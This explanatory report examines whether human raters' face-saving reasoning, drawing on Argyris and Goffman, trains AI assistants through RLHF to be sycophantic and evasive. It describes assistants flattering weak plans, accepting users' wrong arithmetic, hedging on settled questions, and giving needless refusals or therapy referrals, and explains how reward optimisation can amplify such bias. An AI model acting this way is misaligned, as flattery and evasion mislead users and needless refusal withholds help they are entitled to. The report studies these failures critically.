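# Face-saving and defensive reasoning by human raters as a source of assistant misbehaviour

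## How human ratings train an assistant, and the hypothesis about raters

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained partly on human judgement. A rater reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and training then makes answers like it more likely. Assistants trained this way sometimes agree with users who are wrong, praise weak work, or give vague answers when a plain one would be unwelcome. One hypothesis is that this happens because raters say they value honesty but unknowingly reward answers that spare someone embarrassment, confrontation or an admission of error.

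Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a plan for a company that will deliver single cups of coffee to offices. Each cup sells for five dollars, but the coffee costs one dollar and the courier six. A rater compares two answers. The first points out that the company loses two dollars on every cup, so growth would increase the loss, and that the plan fails unless the price rises or each courier carries many cups. The rater prefers the second, which praises the user's energy and the appealing brand, calls the market promising, and lists delivery logistics among the "areas to refine".

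A preference pair consists of the request, the two answers and the rater's mark, but not the reason for the choice. The rater may have skipped the arithmetic, or taken "helpful" to mean encouraging. Or the rater may have felt uncomfortable imagining someone reading the blunt answer, and would sincerely deny that discomfort. The record is the same in each case, which is much of the reason the hypothesis is hard to test.

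### From a mark to a trained assistant

Engineers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They first collect a large set of preference pairs. They then train a second language model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters will prefer. It takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, they train the assistant, which the technical literature calls the policy, to write answers that get high numbers.

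The usual bridge between numbers and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Here r(a) is the score of answer a, and the sigmoid function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' marks as probable as possible.

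If sixty of a hundred raters choose the praise in the coffee pair and forty choose the criticism, the best-fitting score difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of praise, because the sigmoid of that difference is 0.6. An even split gives a difference of zero, and a 75/25 split gives about 1.10. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing, because the fit depends only on the difference between them.

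Usually only one person judges each pair, so the reward model has to estimate the odds from many loosely similar cases. If raters in general favour praise 60 to 40 when a plan is weak, a reward model that learns this pattern will score praise about 0.41 higher on weak plans that no rater saw.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the process at the AI company Anthropic. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, meaning that their predicted probabilities closely matched the choices raters made. This accuracy is good for the method, but if the raters' judgments are biased, the reward model will reproduce that bias.

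In the last step the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Bai and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{policy}_0)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the starting model, policy₀. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so with λ at 0.001 the whole penalty was usually less than 0.1, and the researchers suspected that they could have left it out. By comparison, the difference in reward between praise and criticism is 0.41. A policy that merely imitated the raters would praise weak plans 60% of the time, but training for reward gives the policy an incentive to praise them more often, so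 a small bias can grow.

The reward model also makes mistakes. On a separate test of honesty and helpfulness, Bai and colleagues found three cases in which it was confidently wrong, and in all three it scored an admission of ignorance below a fluent, misleading answer. In the worst case, someone asks how US presidential elections work. One answer apologises for not knowing and suggests Google, while the other explains the Electoral College at length but gets the number of electors wrong. The reward model scored the explanation much higher. This may be because the apology is useless to the person asking and the reward model could not detect the false numbers, rather than because raters passed on a distaste for admitting ignorance. People had also written both answers, whereas the reward model had been trained on comparisons between machine-written ones.

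### Who the raters were and what Anthropic told them

Anthropic's raters for the 2022 data came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and from the freelancing site Upwork. They were not a representative sample, and about twenty prolific workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers chose which raters to keep by spot-checking how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. They did not check whether the raters' labels agreed with anyone else's when selecting them. In a later comparison on about 320 pairs, the raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers roughly 63% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

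Each rater held a conversation with the model, asking for help with any text-based task. At every turn, the rater saw two responses and chose one to continue with. The person who wrote the request therefore also judged the answers, so a rater who pasted in their own business plan would have been rating criticism of their own work. The helpfulness part of the data grew to about 118,000 comparisons over three rounds of collection.

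Anthropic asked raters to choose the "more helpful and honest" response and told them that "lying isn't helpful", but mostly let them use their own sense of what helpfulness meant. The researchers did not expect much fact-checking, and they report that raters often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, though the raters could have found this out by clicking. These choices went against the instruction on honesty, but it is hard to see how preferring a dead link would spare anyone embarrassment. Pay is a simpler explanation, because Mechanical Turk workers were paid by the task, which rewarded quick conversations.

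Raters could indicate how strongly they preferred an answer. The researchers discarded comparisons marked with the weakest preference and counted all the rest equally, so a moderate preference for a warmer tone counted as much as a firm judgment that the other answer was false.

These choices reached well beyond one company. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the public dataset and counted more than 200 models trained on it. They focused on the harmlessness half, for which raters tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful of two responses, so the other became the preferred one. Of the preferred responses they labelled by hand, only 11.8% declined for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to do anything useful, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative.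 A rating shows only which of the two responses the rater judged better, so an evasive answer can be preferred when neither response is both candid and competent.

### What human ratings still decide

By 2026 human preference was one source of reward among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes it from verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the code, and from rubrics, where an AI judge scores an answer against explicit criteria. Verifiable rewards have become the dominant approach for reasoning tasks, according to *PaperGym* (2026). *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a trade-off between preference-based reward models, which apply almost anywhere but are opaque, and verifiable rewards, which are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check.

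Companies combine these signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's published rules of behaviour, and liked by users, but doesn't say how much each one counts. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company still uses crowd workers for "preference selection", alongside training aimed at the values in a written constitution.

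So the hypothesis has less to explain about an assistant's mathematics than it would have had in 2022. It is still just as relevant to requests like the coffee plan, where no program can certify that an answer was suitably tactful. An AI judge with a rubric might reward the answer that names the loss on every cup, if the rubric's writer thought to include that criterion, but the judge may also have leanings from its own training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) attributes a checkable reward that favours a wrong answer to a badly specified check, whereas it treats a preference-based reward model's systematic tilt towards agreement as "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution", which should be traced to the ratings.

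### Sycophancy and evasive hedging

This report concerns two kinds of misbehaviour. The first is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or flattering a user when the situation calls for correction, qualification or criticism. For example, a user writes that 17 times 6 is 112 and asks for the next step, and the assistant continues from 112 instead of correcting it to 102.

Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy more narrowly, as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, so that they can count cases. Other researchers include praise that exceeds the merits of the work, which is what the coffee plan received. An experiment on false factual claims therefore may not tell us about flattery. Anthropic used the broader definition to study its assistant in conversations where people sought personal guidance. An automatic classifier looked for willingness to push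 back, to hold a position under challenge, to keep praise proportional and to speak frankly. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, the company reports sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Frankness can hurt people in both domains, which fits the hypothesis, but both also have few checkable answers, which could explain the higher rates equally well.

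Evasive hedging is vague, indirect or falsely balanced wording that avoids a position the assistant could justify. For example, an assistant asked whether the earth is flat might reply that there are many perspectives on its shape. Calibrated uncertainty looks similar but is desirable, because the doubt expressed matches how likely the answer is to be wrong.

Anthropic's 2022 model was evasive when asked whether one skin colour is better, replying that it was just an AI assistant and "I don't have any opinion on that". Google's LaMDA, an earlier dialogue model, had answered the same prompt by denying that skin colour makes anyone better or worse. Here too, the evasion may have another cause. Bai and colleagues had seen earlier versions of Anthropic's model recommend therapy to users who expressed any displeasure, and attributed this to overtraining on the harmlessness data, where a reply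 like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score. A model can learn evasion from such data even if no rater was protecting anyone's feelings.

### The hypothesis in four links

The hypothesis borrows from the organisational theorist Chris Argyris, who separated the values people state from those their conduct implies, and who agreed when an interviewer for strategy+business described the usual pattern of conduct as geared more to agreement than to truth. Applied to raters, it makes four claims:

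1. Raters profess honesty. If someone asks them what a good answer is, they say it is accurate and frank, including when the truth is unwelcome.
2. Their choices favour face-saving answers. Face is the favourable image of oneself that a person presents and wants others to uphold, and raters choose answers that protect it more often than the quality of those answers warrants.
3. The cause is defensive reasoning that they do not see. They find respectable grounds for the comfortable choice ("more constructive", "better tone") and leave those grounds untested, which protects them from noticing the conflict with what they profess.
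4. Training passes the pattern to the assistant. The reward model picks up the preference as a difference in scores, and the policy learns to flatter and evade.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. Anthropic's instructions asked for honesty, but that doesn't show that the raters believed in it. Raters might openly prefer kindness, in which case they would reward face-saving answers without any hidden conflict. A bias in the ratings might also disappear in training if other rewards outweigh it.

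The claim about defensive reasoning is the riskiest, because many ordinary causes would produce the same ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF assumes that raters hold a real preference and that the task captures it. They note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. On that account, the person who chose praise for the coffee plan was answering a different question from the one the company meant, consistently and without any defensive motive. Other raters may have no settled view and pick something because the task requires a choice. Random picks would only pull the split towards 50/50, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency in two datasets leaned in particular directions. Dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.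 The reward model would learn a bias in one direction whether or not defensiveness caused it.

No study has yet followed one group of raters from what they profess to the behaviour of an assistant trained on their choices. In the closest published account, *Misaligned from Within*, Rogers and Teehankee (2025) argue that language models probably absorb defensive reasoning from the human text they first learn from, before any rater is involved. Both accounts could be true, since human text could supply the habit and human ratings could select for it. If text alone were responsible, however, an assistant should flatter about as much before preference training as after it, and Shapira and colleagues note that sycophancy often becomes more pronounced during that training. Such an increase points to the ratings or the way training uses them, but it doesn't show whether the raters were defending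 anyone's face.

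## Argyris on stated and enacted values

Chris Argyris (1923–2013), a professor at Yale and later at Harvard, studied for decades what managers do when a conversation at work turns embarrassing. He and Donald Schön, his co-author on *Theory in Practice* (1974), developed an account of how people can sincerely believe in one rule while consistently following another. The idea that raters prize honesty but reward face-saving answers applies that account, so the quality of the evidence for the account matters.

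In *Organizational Learning II* (1996), Argyris and Schön assume that people design their actions, even those they perform without thinking. A design has the form "if you want consequence C in situation S, do A". It also includes the values that make C worth having and the assumptions that make A seem likely to work. They call the rule, values and assumptions together a theory of action.

Argyris and Schön hold that each person has two theories of action. The espoused theory is the one people give when they explain or justify what they do, and the theory-in-use is the one their behaviour implies. People often cannot report their theory-in-use, so an observer has to infer it from what they do. More than one theory may fit the same behaviour, so Argyris and Schön treat each inferred theory as a hypothesis to test against further observation.

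*Argyris and Schön's theory on congruence and learning* (Anderson, 1994) retells an example from Argyris's research. A management consultant said that when he disagreed with a client, he would state his understanding of the disagreement and then negotiate over what data could settle it. But a tape recording of such a disagreement showed him arguing for his own view and dismissing the client's. He espoused joint control of the problem, but his theory-in-use was to keep control himself.

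Argyris thought the consultant was competently following a rule other than the one he had described, not lapsing. The distinction matters for raters because a rule they follow whenever an answer might embarrass someone would give the reward model a clear pattern to learn, while occasional lapses would have little effect across thousands of comparisons.

### Model I and Model II

Espoused theories vary widely, but Argyris concluded that theories-in-use hardly vary. He thought nearly everyone under threat uses the same one, which he called Model I. He taught an alternative, Model II, which most people already claim to follow. He described both models in slightly different words in several works, including *The Executive Mind and Double-Loop Learning* (1982) and *Action Science* (1985), which he wrote with Robert Putnam and Diana McLain Smith.

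| | Model I | Model II |
|---|---|---|
| Governing values | Achieve your own purpose; win and do not lose; suppress negative feelings; be rational | Valid information; free and informed choice; internal commitment to the choice |
| Action strategies | Control the situation and the task alone; protect yourself and others without consulting them | State your view with the evidence for it and invite others to test it; share control; minimise face-saving |
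| Consequences | Defensive relationships, mistrust, untested beliefs, growing errors | Less defensiveness, beliefs that others can disprove, better problem solving |

Argyris argues in *Teaching Smart People How to Learn* (1991) that all four Model I values serve to avoid embarrassment, threat and feeling vulnerable or incompetent. A manager who wants to win plans the meeting in private and steers others towards the conclusion. To suppress bad feeling, the manager withholds information, tells white lies or offers false sympathy. Being rational, in this sense, means keeping to facts and figures even when the meeting is really about feelings.

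The 1982 version lists "unilaterally save face" among the strategies, meaning one's own face and other people's. "Unilaterally" is important because a manager who decides alone that a colleague cannot bear criticism, and hides that decision, never finds out whether the colleague could have borne it. Worse, the colleague may sense that the manager is holding something back and become guarded, which the manager then takes as proof that criticism would have gone badly.

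Argyris and Schön add that Model I changes what people mean by ordinary virtues. Concern and caring come to mean acting diplomatically and saying "things that people want to hear". A rater who has absorbed that meaning could choose the praise for the coffee delivery plan because it seems more caring, and feel no conflict with wanting to help.

In the coffee case, a Model II answer would state that the company loses two dollars on every cup, show the prices behind that figure, and ask whether the real costs are different. Model II is easy to mistake for bluntness or for letting other people have their way, but Anderson points out that giving up control is still a unilateral act.

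Argyris used the same framework to distinguish two kinds of learning. In single-loop learning, people change what they do to reach a goal but leave the goal alone, like a thermostat that turns on the heat below 68 degrees. In double-loop learning, they also question the goal, which in this example means asking why the thermostat is set at 68. A company that tells raters to click on web addresses before rewarding answers that contain them is engaged in single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would mean asking whether the answer a rater likes better is the right thing to train on. Model I discourages double-loop learning because questioning a goal exposes the people who chose it to criticism.

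### How defensive reasoning hides itself

Defensive reasoning keeps a person's premises and inferences from being tested publicly. Argyris and Schön illustrate it with the head of information technology at a large electronics firm. The chief executive had told him that his department cost too much and served the company badly, and that he might lose his job. When he called in his staff, they replied that the managers they served did not know what they wanted and expected everything immediately.

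The head of the department privately thought his staff were behaving "like a bunch of babies", but expected a row if he said so. He softened the message by sympathising with their frustration and asking for a credible plan. He also hid the softening, acting as though he had nothing on his mind but the plan. When someone later asked why he had not spoken openly, he looked astonished and said it would only have added fuel to the fire.

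The staff who were asked to guess their boss's private thoughts gave them almost word for word. They explained that they had said nothing because speaking up would have made things worse. Nobody could mention that he was being careful with them without starting the row that his care was meant to prevent. He eventually lost his job to a "tough line officer".

When a whole organisation behaves like this, Argyris and Schön call it a defensive routine, meaning a policy or habit that spares people embarrassment and thereby stops anyone from finding its cause. A common example is the mixed message, as when an executive urges staff to innovate and take risks but also to keep out of trouble. The executive acts as if the two requests were consistent, which makes it hard for staff to point out that they conflict, and hard even to mention that difficulty.

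Argyris explains why people can fail to notice themselves doing this by comparing it to any practised skill, which they use without attention until something goes wrong. Even then, colleagues may play down the error or correct it so gently that the person never realises there was one. People may also be proud of the skill. According to the abstract of Argyris's *Skilled Incompetence* (1986), most managers regard civility as an asset.

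This behaviour can include lies, but it isn't quite the same as lying. The head of information technology knew that he was concealing his opinion, but according to Argyris, people in his position tend not to notice that such concealment breaks their own rules. They are surprised when someone points out the gap, whereas an ordinary hypocrite already knows that he doesn't follow the rule he preaches. Argyris conceded that such inconsistency was already well known, citing the saying "Do as I say, not as I do". He thought the new idea was that the inconsistent behaviour follows a theory of its own, which the person rarely knows about.

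Argyris (1998), in *Organizational Behavior*, writes that most people do not see the gap between their two theories, especially while producing it. But in the same chapter he writes that people who cover up, and then cover up the cover-up, "are aware that they are living a life of dishonesty". Perhaps people notice at some moments and not at others. The hypothesis about raters depends on their not noticing, because a rater who knew she was choosing kindness over truth could tell the company.

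### Reading a left-hand-column case

Argyris asked managers to write cases so that he could infer their theories-in-use without following them around. Each person chose an important problem at work, explained how they had tried or would try to solve it, and divided several pages into two columns. They wrote the conversation as they remembered or expected it in the right-hand column, and what they had thought and felt but not said in the left.

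One case in *Organizational Learning II* came from a chief executive whose firm was in serious financial trouble. He had been telling his immediate subordinates that it was time for "calling a spade a spade" and being straightforward with their own staff. His side of a conversation about cost estimates went roughly as follows.

| What he thought | What he said |
|---|---|
| He hoped the two of them would cooperate and feared they would not. | He was sure they shared the same goals, and they needed to rethink the latest estimates. |
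| Something was wrong with the man, who was missing the most important point. | Some costs could come down, as the man recommended, but a very large problem would remain. |
| The man was refusing responsibility and trying to shift it onto him. | They would have to use these estimates, because that was the reality. |

The other man replied that the latest estimates were not the most reliable and that other people had produced the original ones without his agreement.

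The chief executive's espoused theory is that people should speak plainly in a crisis, which he had been urging everyone to do. His theory-in-use has to be inferred from the two columns together. It might read: "If I think someone is avoiding responsibility, and saying so would cause bad feeling, I talk about the figures, keep my judgement to myself and give no sign that I have one." This keeps the conversation rational and him in control, as expected under Model I.

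His silence also left his suspicion untested. The other man may have been dodging responsibility, or the estimates may really have been unreliable. The chief executive could have found out by saying what he suspected and asking, but he ended with an order instead. A more charitable reading is that he was being tactful at the start of a difficult talk and would have been franker later. Three exchanges are too few to rule that out, which illustrates how much interpretation the method requires.

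In another case, a superior thought a subordinate was making excuses for late software but never said so. Instead, the two men argued about disk space and whether the debugger could be tested before the compiler was finished. Argyris and Schön had expected technical subjects to resist this sort of evasion, because technical claims can be checked, but they report that so far this expectation had failed. Raters could do something similar. A rater who is uncomfortable with a harsh answer can usually find a real but minor fault in it, such as its length or formatting, and mark it down for that.

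### What Argyris collected

Much of the evidence in the 1982 article comes from one exercise. An executive, Y, has to tell an older officer, X, that his work has been below standard for five years. X blames the firm for his decline. Participants read seven of Y's remarks, including one that X seemed to be "carrying a chip" on his shoulder. They then judged how well Y had done, advised him, and wrote out the conversation they would have with Y to give him their verdict, with their unspoken thoughts alongside.

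Argyris reports that fifteen top officers of a five-billion-dollar corporation, including its chief executive, found Y blunt and insensitive and predicted that his manner would make X defensive. The officers then wrote their own conversations with Y. In these, five told him directly that he had failed. The other ten used what Argyris called easing in, asking questions designed to lead Y to a conclusion they had already reached. Both groups had judged Y without testing the judgement, which they had advised him not to do to X.

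They reacted with surprise and disbelief when Argyris pointed out the inconsistency, and a few tried to argue that there was none. Then one objected that nobody would really say to Y what they had written. Another added, smiling, that "we're too smart to say what we think". Argyris found the same pattern in 27 groups, with slightly under 1,000 people in all.

The five direct officers complicate applying the theory to raters. Argyris counted their bluntness as Model I because they delivered a verdict without inviting Y to question it. Model I therefore describes control and untested judgement, and does not predict that people will always be soft. A rater acting on it might reward a harsh answer that wins an argument. The hypothesis about raters assumes that one part of the model, suppressing negative feelings and saving face, dominates when someone compares two answers.

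By 1996 Argyris was reporting similar findings from nearly 6,000 people. A 1993 seminar at Harvard illustrates his method. Thirty-seven financial executives sent in cases beforehand, and he showed them a list of comments from their own left-hand columns, such as "He is baiting me now". When he asked what the comments revealed about the writers, the executives described the writers as opinionated, fearful and closed to learning. He then asked them to analyse these verdicts, and they were surprised to find that the verdicts were also negative and worded in ways that did not encourage inquiry. One participant protested that people would choose their words more carefully if the person they were judging were in the room. In the role-plays that followed, the executives were more diplomatic, but they avoided the threatening subject and acted as if they were not avoiding it.

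Argyris and his colleagues preferred tape recordings to questionnaires because they thought a questionnaire reveals only the espoused theory. They scored the transcripts by counting evaluations (judgements of how well someone was doing) and attributions (claims about someone's motives), and noted whether the wording encouraged others to question them. They also checked whether different scorers agreed, and predicted how particular ways of talking would affect a group.

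Argyris and Schön say that close to 99% of the people they studied used Model I in threatening or embarrassing situations, and that they never saw it produce the opposite of its predicted consequences. The figure covers only those situations, and they do not claim that people reason defensively about everything. Argyris was a little more guarded in his interview with strategy+business, where he said that "most people, so far" were programmed with Model I.

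### Objections, and Argyris's replies

The figure near 99% may be so high because Argyris defined Model I broadly. Stating a criticism outright counted as Model I, and so did hinting at it. Argyris even allowed that someone using Model II sentences could still be acting on Model I if the aim was to win.

Another question is who decides what someone's theory-in-use is. Argyris described reasoning as a ladder. The words someone used are on the lowest rung. The next rung is the meaning that anyone in the culture would recognise, followed by the meaning that a listener's theory-in-use adds, and then the meaning that the researcher adds. So by his own account, his concepts are the furthest from the data. He responded by following the practice he taught others: quote the words, state the inference, and ask the speaker whether it is right. This works well for a claim such as "you told Y he had failed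 and gave no example", which anyone can check against the text, but much less well for a claim that the speaker's real aim was to stay in control.

The problem is harder when the speaker disagrees. Argyris describes a consulting company whose staff helped design a new performance evaluation system, then turned against it after the first unsatisfactory ratings led to six dismissals. They demanded evidence and fair procedure from management but offered no evidence for their own accusations. Argyris wrote down the rules that would explain this behaviour, one of which was to criticise in a way that others cannot check. The consultants found the rules abhorrent, but he writes that in defending themselves they "almost always inadvertently confirmed the rules".

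He may have been right about those consultants. But if agreeing with the diagnosis and denying it both confirm it, the conversation cannot test it. The 1982 article has a similar problem. Argyris tells readers not to worry about remembering their conversations accurately because, if his theory is correct, they cannot write anything inconsistent with their theory-in-use. Yet he also asks readers whose answers differ from those of the executives to send him those answers, because they would help show the gaps in the research.

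Argyris and Schön insist that they try to prove their propositions false, and that working in real organisations does not lead them to lower the standard for doing so. This is plausible for their claims about behaviour. A group of untrained people who stated their criticisms under threat, gave their evidence and invited correction would count against the universality of Model I. It is much harder to think of an observation that would count against a hidden motive when denial is already treated as a symptom. A study of raters would therefore do better to define face-saving choices in advance and have people who do not know the hypothesis label them.

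Argyris's results may also overstate how defensive people are in general, because the cases he describes in detail are about executives and consultants, often in seminars that he led himself. The full sample of 6,000 people included both sexes and, he says, varied widely in education, wealth, minority status and rank. But he also argued that successful professionals are especially prone to defensive reasoning, because they have so rarely failed that they never learned how to deal with failure. The instructions for writing a case also asked for a problem crucial to the writer's own performance. A crowd worker comparing two answers about a stranger's business plan has much less to lose than an executive discussing his own department.

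The written cases are also recollections or imagined conversations. Argyris and Schön reply that they do not claim the words are accurate, only that people reveal their theory-in-use in what they choose to write. They add that the executives at Harvard behaved in the role-plays much as they had in cases written weeks before. This gives their claim some support, but the same instructor had assigned the cases, led the discussion and interpreted the results.

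Independent replication would therefore be very valuable. In work that came out of her master's thesis at the University of Queensland, Anderson wrote in 1994 that Argyris had tested his predictions repeatedly without disconfirming them, but that she knew of no tests by anyone else. The theory was twenty years old by then, though her remark doesn't cover later work. She also doubted that people espouse Model II as uniformly as he thought, since many readily admit to wanting to win, and professions such as law and sales are largely based on trying to win.

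Argyris answered the demand for conventional experiments by saying that they are themselves a form of Model I. He argued in 1998 that experimenters control the situation alone and hide their purpose from the people they study. The resulting advice may then work only if the person using it keeps it secret. For example, the finding that a one-sided message is more persuasive to an unsophisticated audience is no use to a speaker who admits why the audience is hearing only one side. So Argyris preferred to study people while openly trying to change them.

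This is a reasonable criticism of some experiments, but it does not explain why another researcher could not score his transcripts without knowing what he expected to find. Preference data would avoid part of this problem, because raters' choices are behaviour, recorded in large numbers by people who were not trying to prove Argyris right. But the data have no equivalent of his left-hand column, since they do not record why a rater chose one response over another.

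### Three predictions about raters

Argyris did not study raters, and Rogers and Teehankee apply his ideas to the language models themselves. If his account does hold for raters, it makes three testable predictions.

The gap between raters' stated and enacted values should appear under threat. Raters can be expected to choose the accurate answer when it embarrasses nobody, and to favour the softer one more often as frankness becomes more uncomfortable. A fair test would have to keep the questions equally difficult. Finding the flaw in a cherished business plan is more likely to hurt the user than correcting a sum, but it also takes longer, so a careless rater would do worse on it even without being defensive. A better test would compare raters' choices between responses to two plans with the same error, one that the user copied from a textbook and one that the user is proud of having written.

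If the hypothesis is right, raters should be unaware of the gap between their stated values and their choices. They should tell researchers that they prefer the accurate answer, underestimate how often they picked the softer one, and be surprised by the full tally. A rater who readily says she chose the kinder answer because kindness mattered more would be evidence against the hypothesis, even if she picked softer answers as often as other raters did.

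**Telling raters to be honest probably won't close the gap between their stated and enacted values.** People who already believe they are honest can agree with the instruction and carry on as before. Argyris describes a manager at a consulting firm who wanted a frank discussion of a disappointing project. He brought in an outsider whom the team trusted, had the meeting recorded, declared no subject off limits and spent about three hours acknowledging his own mistakes. When he asked the team about theirs, they blamed the client and their managers, and their best suggestion was to "promise less" next time. At another firm, Argyris found that all the top executives agreed on a policy of candour with their staff, but about half were still "easing in" (raising criticism indirectly) and denying it.

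Those people were talking to colleagues and bosses, so an instruction might work better on a rater who works alone and will never meet the user. A clear instruction should certainly work better if raters have merely misunderstood the task. Anthropic told its 2022 raters that lying isn't helpful, but testing whether this worked would require a second group that rated the same answers without being told. Even then, raters might ignore the instruction because they are in a hurry rather than to save face. The instruction's failure would point to defensive reasoning only if the same raters also became softer as the potential embarrassment grew, and misjudged how often they had softened.

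## What a rater may be protecting when choosing between two answers

To test whether raters grow softer as the potential embarrassment grows, researchers have to decide whose embarrassment they mean. In Argyris's cases this was usually obvious, because the person who might take offence was a colleague. It is less obvious for a rater, who works alone comparing two pieces of text. The request may come from a stranger or from the rater, and a machine wrote the words that might offend.

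### Face and politeness

The sociologist Erving Goffman set out his idea of face in "On Face-Work" (1955, reprinted in *Interaction Ritual*, 1967). He argued that in any encounter people take a line, a pattern of words and behaviour that conveys how they see the situation and themselves. Face is the positive social value they claim by taking that line. Someone who shows a friend his plan for a coffee delivery company is presenting himself as a competent founder. If the friend points out that the company would lose money on every cup, the founder can no longer easily keep up that image and may feel ashamed or flustered.

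Goffman distinguished a defensive orientation, which protects one's own face, from a protective orientation, which protects other people's. He expected people to take both at once. Argyris's "defensive reasoning" covers both. In some of Goffman's examples, people behave much like a flattering or evasive assistant. They leave out facts that would contradict someone's claims about himself, and word their replies ambiguously so that "the others' face is preserved even if their welfare is not".

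But Goffman also warned that face-saving behaviour does not reveal a motive. He compared the study of face-saving to the study of traffic rules, which explains how people get past each other but not where they are going or why they follow the rules. One person may spare a colleague's face out of affection, another because she thinks he has a right to that, and another to avoid his anger. People also do it out of habit. So even if researchers proved that raters favour face-saving answers, they would still have to show that defensive reasoning was the cause.

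In *Politeness* (1987), the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a general theory of politeness on Goffman's idea. They divide face into two wishes. Positive face is a person's wish for others to approve of them and their aims, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. Criticism threatens the listener's positive face, while an order threatens the listener's negative face. An apology or an admission of error threatens the speaker's own face. In the coffee case, "you lose two dollars on every cup" threatens the founder's positive face, and "raise the price before you hire anyone" threatens his negative face.

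*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies both kinds of face to AI assistants and defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face. In one of its examples, a user who has had bad falls and near misses with cars while longboarding asks how to become more fearless. A human adviser replied that the fear was healthy. OpenAI's GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence. It stated nothing false, but it accepted a premise that the user would have been better off questioning.

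Researchers still disagree about how widely the theory applies. In *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, Dimitrova-Galaczi attributes the lack of a uniform definition of politeness to a tension between its universal and language-specific features. This could matter for ratings because Anthropic recruited the Mechanical Turk raters for its 2022 data in the United States, and an answer that seemed tactful to them might seem evasive elsewhere.

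### Whose face a rating could protect

A rater who wrote the request has her own face to protect. If she pastes in her business plan and one answer points out serious flaws in it, choosing that answer means accepting that she made those mistakes. The same can happen when a stranger wrote the plan, if the rater would have reasoned the same way, since the criticism then applies to her reasoning too.

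A rater may instead be protecting a user she imagines. Goffman thought people feel for other people's face as immediately as for their own, but he was mainly describing people who deal with each other. In a footnote, he repeats a senior British civil servant's cynical rule that when the public interest requires someone's removal, a junior clerk's feelings count for nothing and a Permanent Secretary's count for a great deal. An imagined user has even less power over a rater than the clerk had over the civil servant, so by that rule raters should find it easy to be frank.

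A rater may also be protecting the face of the company whose assistant is speaking. Goffman allowed that people can share an image with a larger group, as when someone makes a good showing for his profession. A rater who identified with the company might dislike answers in which its assistant apologises or admits ignorance. Such identification seems unlikely in a freelancer paid by the task, but it may be more plausible among the 30 or so "select" workers with whom Bai and colleagues kept in daily contact over Slack.

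A rater protecting the company and a rater protecting the user can also make opposite choices. Suppose the assistant correctly says that 17 times 6 is 102 and the user insists on 112. The rater protecting the user prefers an answer that accepts 112, while the rater protecting the company prefers one that keeps to 102, because it makes the company look competent. If the assistant made the error and the user caught it, the first rater would welcome a full apology and the second would prefer an answer that plays the error down. So concern for the company could explain why an assistant avoids admitting its mistakes, but not why it abandons correct answers under pressure.

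Finally, raters may worry about their standing with whoever checks their work. Companies often check raters by sending everyone some comparisons that researchers have already labelled and rewarding raters whose choices match the labels. This gives raters a reason to guess what the researchers want. If the researchers have asked for honesty and a rater expects them to notice errors, concern for her reputation pushes her towards the answer that makes the correction.

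Bai and colleagues did not use this system because it did not suit open-ended conversations. They tried having workers review each other's conversations, but workers who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between answers was harder. They went back to judging workers mainly on their writing. Workers on that project therefore had little reputational reason to choose one answer over another. A company that did use agreement scores, however, might be teaching its raters to avoid difficult subjects.

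### Experiments on withholding bad news

Because Argyris interpreted his own cases, experiments by other researchers are a useful check on his claim that people withhold unwelcome truths. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser ran a classic one in 1970 and called the result the MUM effect, for keeping "Mum about Undesirable Messages". Their participants thought they had come to compare deodorants. While they worked, they heard that another participant, Glenn Lester, should call home at once. Some heard that there was very good news for him, and others that there was very bad news. The experimenters then left, and an actor playing Lester walked in.

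*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 35 of 36 participants told a man that there was a message for him about a call. When the news was good, 82% also told him that it was good, but only 26% told him when it was bad, even after he asked whether they knew anything else about the call. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, both groups felt equally responsible for passing on the message, so a difference in their sense of duty does not explain the result.

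In a follow-up from 1972, participants sat in a waiting room with two actors, one of whom was expecting news. The actors left, the news arrived, and one of them came back. If the person expecting the news returned, every participant passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. If the other actor returned, 85% explained whether the news was good or bad. People were more willing to share bad news when the listener was not the person it would hurt. A rater judging answers to a stranger's request never speaks to that stranger, so this result gives some reason to doubt that she would hold back bad news.

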